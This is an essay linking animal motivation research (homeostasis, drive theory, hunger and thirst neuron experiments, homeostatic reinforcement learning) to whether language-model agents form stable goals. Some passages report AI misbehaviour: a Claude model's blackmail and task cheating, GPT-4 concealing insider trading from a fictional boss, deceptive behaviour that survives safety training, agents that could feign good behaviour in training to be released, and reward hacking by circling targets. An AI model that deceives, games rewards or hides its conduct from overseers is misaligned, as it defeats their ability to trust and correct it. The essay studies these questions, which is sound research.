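# What animal motivation research implies about goal formation in artificial agents

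## Needs, rewards and goals: the terms of the question

Research on animal motivation studies why an animal starts an activity, keeps at it and eventually stops. When an animal seeks food, water or warmth, part of the answer is that its body runs short of these and has to restore them. Artificial agents now also work at tasks for long stretches, but they have no body that could run short of anything. Whether they can still have goals, and whether those goals can last, depends a good deal on how we define need, reward and goal.

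A thirsty rat searches for water because its body has lost water. When a user tells a language-model agent to fix a faulty program, the agent keeps working because of a loop of ordinary code and whatever tendencies training has left in its language model (a neural network that produces text). The loop, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*, passes the request and the relevant files to the model, runs whatever command the model writes, feeds the result back and repeats. The agent usually stops when the model writes that the job is done, or when it reaches the operator's limit on steps or money.

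The rat, by contrast, stops drinking when it has drunk about as much as it needs, but tens of minutes before the water reaches its circulation (Ryan, 2018, *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*). To find out how, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body absorbs no water. The brain cells that promote thirst still became less active, in proportion to the amount drunk, and stayed that way for tens of minutes. The effect wore off with repeated sham drinking. Liu and colleagues conclude that the animal had learned to predict its future bodily state from water passing through its mouth.

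So the rat stops drinking because of a prediction, and one could say that an agent that declares a bug fixed also stops because of a prediction. The difference is that the rat's body corrects a wrong prediction, which loses its effect if the water never arrives.

### Needs and incentives

*Homeostasis* means keeping an internal variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, close to a *set point*, the value or narrow range to which the body returns that variable after a disturbance. In the classical picture, the body detects a deviation from the set point and then acts to correct it. For example, a person who overheats sweats until their temperature comes down. *Biological Prescience* (2021) calls the deviation the error.

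A *drive* is a motivational state that grows as a regulated variable moves away from its set point. Hunger and thirst are the standard examples. According to Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, much of psychology from about 1900 to the 1970s explained motivation by drives and explained reward as the reduction of those drives.

*Allostasis* is regulation in advance of a deficit. The physiologist Peter Sterling and the biologist Joseph Eyer introduced the term in 1988, because many bodily variables change before anything has gone wrong. *Stratodynamics* (2026) lists some of the evidence: cortisol rises before waking, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the pancreas can release insulin at the sight or smell of food. The body may even leave a set point as part of this regulation. In an example from *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (2016), an animal that expects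 to meet an enemy lets its hormones and circulation depart from their usual levels to be ready to fight or run.

Sterling wanted allostasis to replace homeostasis altogether. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* (2019) recounts the critics' reply that the founders of the older concept already knew that bodily variables vary. Some writers now speak of "reactive" and "predictive" homeostasis. In *Bridging physiology and psychology*, Kamel-ElSayed, Waly and Mohiyeddini (2026) treat prediction as an extension of feedback and note that some variables, such as blood acidity, leave very little room for it. Both sides accept that animals act before a deficit arrives, which matters more than the choice of term because an animal that corrected only present shortages would have no reason to store food.

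An *incentive* is an outcome, or a cue for it, that attracts an animal by its own properties and not only by the need it relieves. Needs and incentives work together. A lack of water, for example, raises the reward value of water, a point that Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, traces to 1969 work by the psychologist Dalbir Bindra. Berridge describes how a thirsty rat becomes intensely active, as though searching, when it meets a cue for water, but not when it is in a place where it has merely been thirsty before. The cue's momentary pull is called incentive salience, or "wanting", and is distinct from the pleasure of the drink.

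### Reinforcement learning

In computer science, "reward" has a narrower meaning from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training an agent by trial and feedback. At each step the agent is in some *state*, meaning the situation as the method describes it. It takes an *action*, which leads to a new state, and receives a *reward*, a number that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. At the start the policy is based on very little experience, so the agent has to try some actions at random or it may never discover the better ones.

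Most tasks pay off late, so the method needs a way to weigh later rewards against earlier ones. It multiplies each reward by a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. The factor lies between 0 and 1. The total, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the return, is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy.

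Suppose a small robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it gets a reward of 3 at once and the episode ends. If it turns right, it gets nothing for three steps and then 10 on the fourth. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The last position in the right-hand corridor has a value of 10. Working backwards, we multiply by γ at each step, which gives 9, then 8.1, then 7.29 at the junction. Since 7.29 is more than 3, the best policy is to turn right. If γ is 0.5 instead, turning right is worth only 1.25, so the best policy is to turn left. The rewards are the same in both cases, but a lower γ reduces the value of delayed rewards more.

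Doubling every reward in the example should not change which way the robot turns. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) make the general point that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences among courses of action that it helps to express. The definitions do not specify where the reward comes from. A programmer can tie it to a simulated robot's falling battery or to a score in chess without changing the mathematics of learning.

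### How language-model agents are trained

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a typical training sequence that begins with text prediction, though developers vary it. Developers collect a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the network to give a higher probability to each token based on the ones before it. This can take months for a large commercial model. The resulting model can continue almost any text but isn't yet very good at following requests.

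In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples of what they want, such as instructions with good answers, problems worked out step by step, and correct uses of software tools.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, where the state is the text so far and the policy is the network. In one version, people compare the model's answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to score answers much as those people would. Training then pushes the language model towards higher scores. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward directly, for instance +1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one. A widely used algorithm has the model produce several answers to the same problem and computes each answer's reward from how well it did relative to the others.

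No step in this sequence refers to a bodily need. Training uses word probabilities, raters' preferences and checkers' verdicts, none of which depends on an internal variable that the model must keep near a set point. The training text contains a lot about hunger and thirst, so a model learns to write about them fluently, but learning to describe thirst does not make it short of water. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, cites the view that a language model is a "disembodied computational entity" that did not learn language by living in a shared world, as people do.

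Thirst and training rewards also differ in timing. Thirst acts on the rat while it is searching, whereas training rewards change the network and have normally ended by the time a user hands the agent a broken program. Some harnesses continue to adapt the agent's behaviour from feedback, but an agent can work well without receiving any reward during the job.

### Reward, goal and instruction

A *goal* is an outcome that an agent represents and acts to bring about, adjusting its actions when circumstances or the outcome's value change. This adjustment separates a goal from a habit. Abel and Ho mention a standard test in which a rat learns where to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence of a goal, but if it keeps going there, it is probably acting out of habit.

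Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the reward used to train an agent is not necessarily the trained agent's goal, though people often speak as if it were. In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash in, and those computations were about trash, not necessarily about the button. Turner accepts that an agent could come to pursue the reward signal itself, but holds that training with reward does not make this the default.

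A harder case is a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motives would do best under such training, and find several that do equally well or nearly so. The agent might seek reward for its own sake. It might have a long-term goal, and earn reward now so that it will be released and able to pursue that goal. Or it might have several narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together happen to produce high reward. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that these agents could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. We therefore can't tell which goal an agent has from its record of rewards.

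The reward can also fail to match what the designer intended. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives reward for hitting intermediate targets on the way to a destination. It learns to circle the destination forever, collecting reward and never arriving. A better reward might fix this. But Abel and Ho report, from earlier work by Abel and others, that some aims cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation. For example, a driver passing through two towns may keep left in both or right in both, but must not switch sides. For left-left to beat left-right, keeping left in the second town must earn more than keeping right there, but for right-right to beat right-left it must earn less, so no fixed pair of rewards can do both.

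An *instruction* is text that a user or developer gives the agent, usually after training is over. The request to fix a program is more text for the model to respond to, and whether it comes to work as a goal depends on how training has shaped the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a slight mismatch between an agent's instruction and what it pursued. They told the agent to reach a particular square on a grid that also held a key but no door for it to open. The agent reached the square in nearly every run, but in 17% of runs it also picked up the key. Perhaps it did so because keys are usually worth having in the games and stories that models learn from, but the experiment does not establish that.

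### Stable goals and bounded objectives

A *stable goal* is one that persists over time, across situations and despite distraction. A goal does not persist over time if an agent sets out to fix a bug but is tidying an unrelated file two hundred steps later. It does not persist across situations if the agent fixes bugs in one programming language but only makes the error message disappear in another. It does not persist despite distraction if the agent drops the repair because a comment in the code mentions something more interesting.

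An agent can show one of these marks without another, and the grid experiment illustrates how researchers measure them. Arghal and colleagues mirrored and rotated the grids, and swapped the start with the destination, none of which changes the task's difficulty. The agent did not do significantly worse in the statistical sense, so on this narrow test its behaviour held up across situations. But the useless key did distract it. When the key was present, 75% of the agent's mistaken moves went towards it. Where two equally short routes led to the destination and a key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, and it reached the destination slightly less often than on the same grid without a key (71% against 76%). The model, GPT-OSS-20B, was fairly small, so these figures illustrate the marks better than they show how the best current agents behave.

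Persistence over time is the hardest of the marks to test cleanly. The agent chose worse moves when it was further from the destination, but the longer journeys were also harder, and Arghal and colleagues warn that failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of the goal. Stopping does not necessarily mean that a goal is unstable either. A rat that has drunk enough walks away from the water, but it comes back when it is thirsty again. A fair test of persistence must distinguish an agent that stops because it has finished from one that has drifted away from its goal.

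A *bounded objective* has a best attainable value, and getting more of the thing pursued beyond that point brings no gain or does harm. Keeping between 40 and 60 litres of water in a tank is a bounded objective. With an *unbounded objective*, such as collecting as much water as possible, more always counts as better. Thirst is bounded, and so is hunger, which Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses as its model of a want that is now fairly cheap to satisfy. Reinforcement learning in its usual form looks unbounded, since the agent's task is to make the return as large as possible. But a designer can write the reward so that it peaks when the tank is in range, and Abel and Ho point to recent work on extending the method to goals of the form "keep this quantity within this range".

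There are three main views of where goals come from. The first is that they depend on bodily needs, the second is that suitable rewards can produce them without any need, and the third is that motives are built from cues, bodily states and past rewards together. It is disputed whether agents without needs keep stable goals, whether a bounded objective limits an agent's behavior in theory, whether it does so in experiments, and whether building needs into a machine would make it safer.

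## The view that goals depend on bodily needs

An animal dies if it runs out of food, water or warmth. On this view, animals want things because wanting leads them to meet such bodily needs. By the same reasoning, a machine without such needs might still follow instructions, but it would have no reason of its own to prefer one outcome to another.

### From homeostasis to drive

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s and explained the idea to general readers in *The Wisdom of the Body* in 1932. Cannon noticed that the blood's temperature, salt and sugar stay nearly constant through exercise, cold weather and missed meals. The body does much of this regulation internally, for instance by shivering or releasing sugar from the liver. But it can't make its own food, so the animal has to find some. Cannon held that hunger drives the animal to do this, and that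 thirst drives it to find water.

The psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of learning on similar foundations in the 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*. In Hull's theory, an animal learns a response when a need diminishes soon after it. A hungry rat presses a bar and eats, its need falls, and the connection between seeing the bar and pressing it becomes stronger. Hull called the strength of this connection habit strength (H) and multiplied it by drive (D) to get the animal's tendency to respond (E):

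E = H × D

Habit strength depends on the rat's past rewards, and drive depends on how hungry it is now. Suppose that ten rewarded presses bring habit strength to 0.5, twenty bring it to 0.75 and thirty to 0.875, out of a maximum of 1. Hull's learning curve has this shape, with each block of practice closing the same fraction of the remaining gap. Multiplying habit strength by drive gives a mildly hungry rat with a drive of 4 a tendency to press of 2, 3 and 3.5. For a hungrier rat with a drive of 8, the tendency is 4, 6 and 7. The difference between the two rats therefore grows with training, whereas it would stay at 4 if habit and drive were added together. The formula also implies that a rat with no drive won't press at all, however well it has learned to.

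Hull's main evidence that drives such as hunger multiply the effect of training came from experiments by Williams in 1938 and Perin in 1942. Both trained rats that had gone about 23 hours without food to press a bar, and gave different groups different numbers of rewarded presses. They then stopped the food rewards and counted how many more times each rat pressed. Williams tested his rats after 22 hours without food, and Perin tested his after 3. The hungrier rats pressed more, and the difference was larger in the groups with more training, as Hull's formula requires.

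The 1932 paper *Hunger as A Factor in Learning* bears on whether hunger protects a goal from distraction. The experimenter made a loud noise while chickens and rabbits were eating. The noise interrupted their feeding at first, but this effect wore off with repetition, and it wore off sooner in the hungrier animals.

*Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* notes that Hull's 1943 book left open the exact relation between drive and hours of deprivation. Hull specified this relation for hunger in 1949, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*. In his account, drive rises roughly in a straight line for the first 3 hours without food, levels off, and then climbs again to a peak at about 59 hours. It then falls as starvation weakens the animal, and at about 100 hours it is too low to produce any response.

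By then the formula also included the intensity of the signal, the delay before the reward, and the amount of food in the reward. The amount of food doesn't fit easily into a theory based purely on need, because it isn't a fact about the animal's body. Stronger evidence against the theory came from experiments in which animals learned for rewards that relieved no need.

Hours of deprivation are also only a rough guide to need. *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation to obtain water*, a 2012 study of monkeys, found that the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood helps to set how much the animal values a drink. A small region at the front of the brain senses this concentration. Animals start drinking when an infusion of salty water raises it slightly, but not if that region is damaged.

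### Switching hunger and thirst on

Hull had to infer drive from deprivation and behaviour, but neuroscientists can now turn something very like it on and off. They insert a gene that makes a chosen group of neurons respond to light, then shine light into the brain through a thin optical fibre.

Researchers at Stanford did this with neurons that become active when a mouse has gone 48 hours without water. Mice that had already drunk as much as they wanted began drinking soon after the light came on, and drank more when it flashed faster. They also avoided the side of the cage where the light came on. The researchers then left the light on and gave the mice a lever that switched it off for 20 seconds at a time. The mice learned to press it vigorously, pressed more when the stimulation was stronger, and kept pressing for the whole half-hour session. Pressing brought them no water, only a pause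 in the activity of their thirst neurons. Allen, one of the researchers, told Yale Scientific that the study gave a neural basis to a "long-discarded theory from psychology". *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*, from a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reached a similar conclusion about a neighbouring group of thirst neurons.

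The most important neurons for hunger are the AgRP neurons, named after a protein they produce (agouti-related peptide). They are in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and become more active as an animal runs short of energy. Switching them on makes a full mouse eat voraciously. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoided having these neurons switched on, and came to prefer flavours and places they had encountered while the neurons were silenced. This fits Hull's account well because it suggests that hunger is unpleasant and that animals learn from its relief. However, it is weaker evidence than the lever experiment, because avoiding a place takes less effort than working to end the stimulation.

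Other recordings published the same year cast doubt on this account. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) gave AgRP neurons a protein that glows when the neurons are active and measured the glow through an optical fibre. They fasted mice overnight, then put a pellet of ordinary chow in the cage. The glow fell by 37% within five minutes, and on average 96% of the drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had almost no effect. Peanut butter had a larger effect than chow, even inside a container that let the mice see and smell it but not eat it.

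The neurons that are supposed to drive eating go quiet just before eating starts. Under Hull's formula, a drop in drive should weaken the response, but the mice still ate.

One explanation is that these neurons mainly make an animal look for food. Zachary Knight, who led the research, told UCSF (2015) that drugs acting on them might change "the decision to go to the grocery store" but not necessarily the decision to take another bite. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015) recorded the neurons' electrical activity more directly. They found that it dropped when food became available but stayed higher than in full mice, and suggested that the remaining activity could keep the animal eating.

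Another explanation is that hunger outlasts the neurons' activity. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, stimulated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would after a night without food. One minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Half an hour produced close to the full effect, and delaying the food by 30 minutes weakened the effect only modestly. The mice also worked for food after the stimulation ended, pressing the lever that delivered it 223 times on average, compared with 28 presses on a lever that did nothing.

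Thirst worked differently. Stimulating one group of thirst neurons while water was available made mice drink heavily, but stimulating them for an hour beforehand had no effect on later drinking. The brain seems to have at least two ways of turning a need into behaviour, only one of which depends on the need signal staying on.

In the 2016 experiments, activity in the hunger neurons was also rewarding in itself, which seems to contradict the finding that mice avoid it. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They used a drug to activate the hunger neurons while measuring dopamine, a chemical messenger important in motivation. Dopamine hardly changed when there was no food. Activating the neurons made the dopamine response to food much larger, but it made the response to cocaine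 smaller. Hunger could therefore be unpleasant in itself and still make eating more rewarding.

Suppressing dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared reduced how much the mice ate over the next half hour, but suppressing them between minutes 10 and 15 had no effect. When the food was a new kind of pellet, the dopamine response was modest at first and grew once the mice had tried it. Hunger apparently has to combine with what the animal has learned about food.

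This evidence supports the idea that needs organise behaviour. Hunger raises the value of food in particular, so it is more selective than Hull thought when he proposed that a drive could partly energise habits learned under a different drive. But the stimulation experiments complicate the view, because the mice that pressed a lever 223 times were well fed. A signal that usually accompanies a need was enough to make them pursue food, and an engineer could presumably build such a signal without building a body. A defender of the view can reply that the signal has this effect only because it tracked a real need over the history of the species. That is plausible, but it explains the behaviour by the needs of the mice's ancestors rather than their own.

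### The argument about machines

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio brought the idea to artificial intelligence. AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals these are. A chess program is no worse off after losing a game. They proposed building machines from soft materials full of sensors, so that the world could damage the machine, the machine could detect the damage, and it would have to keep its own condition within safe limits. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, summarises their claim as being that such a machine would have states that matter to it, in a way that objectives specified from outside do not. (The suggestion that vulnerable machines would also be more empathetic is a further claim.)

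Man and Damasio's argument is based on harm. A related argument comes from the enactive approach, which holds that mind grows out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. A bacterium constantly rebuilds its own membrane and internal chemistry, and will fall apart if it stops. Sugar is good for the bacterium because of what it has to do to stay alive, whether or not anyone is watching. A robot that moves towards a lamp stays in one piece whether it reaches the lamp or not, so reaching the lamp matters to its designer rather than to the robot.

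Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of the main writers in this school, refined the view by arguing that self-maintenance alone can't explain why a living thing would act before it was too late, because it distinguishes only between alive and dead. The living thing must also be able to detect that it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and do something about it. In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned these ideas into two requirements for artificial agents. The agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct system, and it must regulate its interactions with the world to remain viable.

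One camp has a stricter standard than the other for what counts as a need. A robot that monitors its battery and returns to its charger has something like hunger, and Zare counts a falling battery as a possible artificial need if the whole control system responds to it. A strict enactivist would disagree, because a robot with a flat battery remains intact and will work again when someone recharges it, whereas a mouse that has starved to death can't be revived.

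Leaving that disagreement aside, the shared argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A system has goals of its own only if outcomes can be better or worse for the system itself.
2. Outcomes can be better or worse for a system only if it has needs, meaning conditions that it must keep up by its own activity in order to go on existing or functioning.
3. A language-model agent has no such needs. Its network stays the same whether it fixes the bug or not.
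4. So a language-model agent has no goals of its own.

The strong form of the view holds that an agent without bodily needs has no goals, and that saying it "wants" something is a figure of speech. The weak form allows that such an agent has goals in some useful sense, but holds that it borrows them from its instructions, training data and developers. According to the weak form, a different prompt or a long conversation can easily displace these goals because nothing in the agent depends on them.

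The usual definition of a goal doesn't mention needs, so anyone defending the strong form has to argue for a more demanding definition, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle that. Researchers can test the weak form because it makes a prediction about behaviour.

### Language models without stakes

Zare's paper is the most direct recent application of the argument to language models. It is about emotion and character, but much of it also applies to goals. Zare accepts that current models contain working representations of emotions. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, altering these representations changed how often the model used blackmail or cheated on tasks. In Zare's view, however, the model has nothing at stake. It can describe shutdown as bad for a character in a story, and developers can train it to avoid shutdown, but in both cases a predicted shutdown threatens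 nothing that the model is working to maintain.

Zare considers the objection that if emotions are defined by their function, a text description of the agent's internal condition should serve as well as a body, provided it steers attention and action. Zare replies that the agent can ignore a sentence about low power, a later sentence can contradict it, and a new prompt can overwrite it. None of this is possible with an empty battery, because a need limits what the agent can do next regardless of what the agent writes about it.

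Zare supports the claim that borrowed commitments are fragile with a 2024 study by Kovač and others, which found that the ranking of the values models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. Zare also cites work from 2025 showing that researchers can strengthen or weaken a model's character traits from inside the network, and concludes that a model's persona is a setting that others can adjust. The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the mouse experiments adjusted hunger in much the same way. Researchers can change a mouse's interest in food from outside with a light and a fibre, and nobody concludes that the interest isn't the mouse's own.

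Zare argues that a system with needs but no lasting memory would have passing feelings but no character. On this account, to have lasting character, the system would also require a continuous history and a model of itself to which its values are attached. If the same holds for goals, giving an agent a body wouldn't be enough to make its goals stable.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, supports the claim that models borrow their goals, though without arguing from needs. Shkolnikov looks at experiments that seem to show models deceiving people for their own ends. In one of the best known, Scheurer and others told GPT-4 to act as an investment manager and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and then hid this from a fictional boss. Shkolnikov points out that the role and the pressure to perform both came from the prompt, and that the model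 made the trade at substantially different rates when the researchers changed their instructions about such conduct. Shkolnikov compares this to a person reading out a misleading script, who may deceive the listener even though whoever wrote the script planned the deception.

Another of Shkolnikov's examples concerns whether a model retains anything between one message and the next. Someone asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several messages later, they ask for the number and the model answers 7. If we remove all randomness from the model until the final answer and play the game many times, the model is in exactly the same state in every game up to that point. Yet it may name different numbers at the end, so it can't have chosen them earlier. A thirsty rat, by contrast, stays short of water while it attends to something else. An agent that wrote its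 number in private notes would do better in this game, and many agents do keep notes, but then the notes are what preserve the commitment.

None of this shows that a borrowed goal must be weak. Shkolnikov also mentions experiments in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively, and the behaviour survived later safety training even though it came entirely from the researchers. People take most of their values from parents, teachers and friends, as Zare acknowledges, and often keep them for life. The weak form of the view therefore needs evidence about how firmly agents hold their goals, in addition to evidence about where those goals came from.

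### Does having goals require having needs?

The second premise is the least secure step in the argument. Every creature known to pursue goals also has needs, but this is limited evidence that goals require needs, because all of those creatures are made of cells and descend from the same ancestors, so in an important sense they are a single example. Evolution could also explain the pattern. Animals that pursued goals while neglecting their bodies would have left few descendants, so the surviving goal-seekers would all have needs even if goals could exist without them.

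People can also pursue goals at the expense of their needs. A hunger striker may hold to a political aim for weeks even though the need for food works against it.

Hull's theory might explain how a hunger striker's goal could come from bodily needs even while it opposes them. A neutral thing that regularly accompanies the relief of a need can become rewarding in its own right, and through chains of such associations a person might come to care about money, praise or justice. Even if people's goals develop this way, that wouldn't rule out training producing lasting goals in artificial agents by some other route.

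Enactive writers reply instead that they are analysing what it is for something to be good or bad for a system, and never meant to generalise from examples. On their analysis, things can be good or bad only for a system that has to keep itself going. Some of them loosen this requirement so that the system can maintain a habit or a way of life instead of a metabolism, which helps with the case of the hunger striker. But we can't predict how a machine will behave from an argument about what goals are. An agent might work on a project for months, resist every distraction and find its way around every obstacle, and a strict enactivist could still say that it had no goal of its own. People who have to live with the agent would still want to know that it behaves this way.

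Zare is more modest and doesn't claim to have proved that no other design could have a character. Zare says a loop made entirely of text would qualify if the agent couldn't ignore it and depended on it to keep running. By that test, some ordinary software may already come close. An agent stops when it reaches its operator's spending limit, whatever it has written about wanting to continue. If it also tracked the money left and changed its plans as the money ran out, it would have a rough equivalent of a need without having a body.

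## How homeostatic reinforcement learning turns needs into rewards

Hull's theory explained why a hungry rat presses a bar, but not how the rat could work out a long route to food. Reinforcement learning can find the route, but somebody has to supply the reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a theory first published in 2011, combines the two by defining reward as the reduction of a drive computed from variables that describe the body's internal state. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives the fullest account of the theory.

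Keramati and Gutkin also wanted to avoid a circular argument. Psychologists say that animals seek rewards, but they often define a reward as whatever animals seek. We can measure the water in an animal's blood without knowing what the animal will do next. If reward is defined by quantities like this, we can test whether animals seek it.

### From internal state to reward

The theory describes the body as a list of numbers, such as its temperature and its levels of sugar and water. With two numbers, we can draw the body's state as a point on a map, and more numbers simply add more dimensions. The set point is another point on the same map, and drive measures how far apart the two points are:

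D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point, and the other variables follow the same notation. The vertical bars take the size of each difference, so being too hot raises drive just as being too cold does. The exponents n and m are free parameters that set the shape of the drive function.

When both exponents are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin say that exponents of 1 give this distance, but exponents of 1 give the sum of the separate deviations. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a later review of the theory by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), gives the correct values but swaps the letters n and m.

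When the animal eats, drinks or warms itself, its internal state changes. The reward is the amount by which drive falls:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If drive rises, the reward is negative, which makes it a punishment.

Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2. With a single variable, drive is then the square of the deficit. A meal that supplies 4 units earns these rewards:

| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
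|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal produces less reward as the animal fills up. A 4-unit meal produces no reward when the animal is 2 units short of its set point, because it leaves the animal 2 units over. At the set point, the meal produces negative reward. An agent rewarded this way therefore needs no separate rule for when to stop eating.

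Larger meals also bring diminishing returns. At a deficit of 10, a meal of 8 units earns a reward of 96, which is less than twice the 64 for a meal of 4. A coin toss for 8 or nothing is therefore worth only 48 on average, so the animal should prefer a certain meal of 4. Earlier models often multiplied the size of a meal by the level of deprivation, which makes a bigger meal always better for a hungry animal. An experiment could distinguish those models from this theory, in which a meal is worth most when it exactly fills the deficit and a large enough one has negative value.

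One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. With a hunger deficit of 3 and no other need, enough food to remove the deficit gives a reward of 9. If the animal also has a thirst deficit of 4, drive starts at √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or about 18.4, and the same food lowers it to 16, a reward of only about 2.4. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

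These results depend on choosing the exponents so that n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. Making n greater than m causes drive to climb more steeply further from the set point, so a meal is worth more to a hungrier animal. With both exponents at 2 and only one need, each unit of food would earn a reward of 1 until the deficit was gone, however large the deficit had been. Making m greater than 1 lets thirst reduce the value of food. If m were 1, the needs would add up without affecting one another. So the idea of a need does not by itself imply that hunger makes food more rewarding or that thirst makes it less so. The theory gets both effects from the shape of the drive, which has to be right for real animals.

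### Why discounting matters

Suppose we add up the rewards over three steps, without discounting:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

The intermediate drives cancel out when the rewards are added up, so the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, no matter how many steps there are. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

A serious problem with rewarding reductions in drive is that the summed reward doesn't depend on how hungry the animal gets along the way. For example, if drive is the square of the deficit, two animals with a deficit of 3 both start with a drive of 9. One eats at once and stays at its set point, earning 9, 0 and 0. The other lets its deficit grow to 5 and then to 10 before eating enough to reach the set point. Its drive goes from 9 to 25 to 100 to 0, so it earns −16, −75 and 100. Both animals earn 9 in total, although the second got hungrier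 in two of the three steps.

Discounting makes their totals differ. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first animal still earns 9, but the second earns −16 − 67.5 + 81 = −2.5.

To see why this works in general, we can collect the terms for each drive. D₁ appears as −D₁ in the first reward and as +γD₁ in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The later drives follow the same pattern, with an extra γ for each step. If the path ends at the set point, we get

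discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the discounted sum of the animal's deviations. For the second animal, this sum is 25 + 90 = 115, and the formula again gives 9 − 0.1 × 115 = −2.5. The starting drive is fixed and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the path that earns the most reward also has the least discounted deviation. When γ is 1, the formula multiplies the deviations by zero, so they don't affect the total reward.

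Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals discount future rewards, but their proof doesn't go that far. If the reward at each step were minus the current drive, an agent would lose reward by staying hungry even without discounting. The problem arises only because the theory rewards changes in drive. Still, rewarding changes seems to help in practice. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several homeostatic rewards, taken from earlier studies, in agents that controlled their own movements, and rewarding the fall in drive worked best.

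The proof describes the best policy, but an animal has to survive while it learns its policy. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from the set point with no knowledge and moved one unit towards it or away from it on each trial. An agent that chooses at random rarely goes far in one direction, since the chance of ten consecutive steps away from the set point is about one in a thousand. When it returns to a state it has left before, it has already learned that moving away from the set point there brought a punishment. None of the 100,000 agents got more than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 trials.

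Agents in a similar simulation stayed within bounds even when γ was 1, so the immediate punishment for each step away seems to protect them somewhat in a case the proof doesn't cover. But the steps in the simulation were small, and an animal that can reach a fatal state in a single action, for example by eating something poisonous, gets no earlier punishment to warn it.

### Acting before a need arises

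Animals often act before they have a deficit. Hull's theory struggled with this because the action can raise drive in the short term. Keramati and Gutkin test their theory on a 1980 experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham injected rats with alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol cools the body, and on the first day the rats' temperature dropped well below normal, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had apparently learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared.

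An example with the same exponents as before shows why this helps. Suppose the alcohol takes effect two steps after the cue and lowers the animal's temperature by 4 units for one step. If the animal does nothing, its drives after the cue are 0, 16 and 0, and its discounted reward is −1.44. If it warms itself by 2 units at the cue, it is 2 units too warm, then 2 units too cold, then back to normal. Its drives are 4, 4 and 0, and its discounted reward is −0.76. Warming up gives an immediate reward of −4, but the animal still does better overall because two deviations of 2 units reduce its discounted reward less than one deviation of 4 units.

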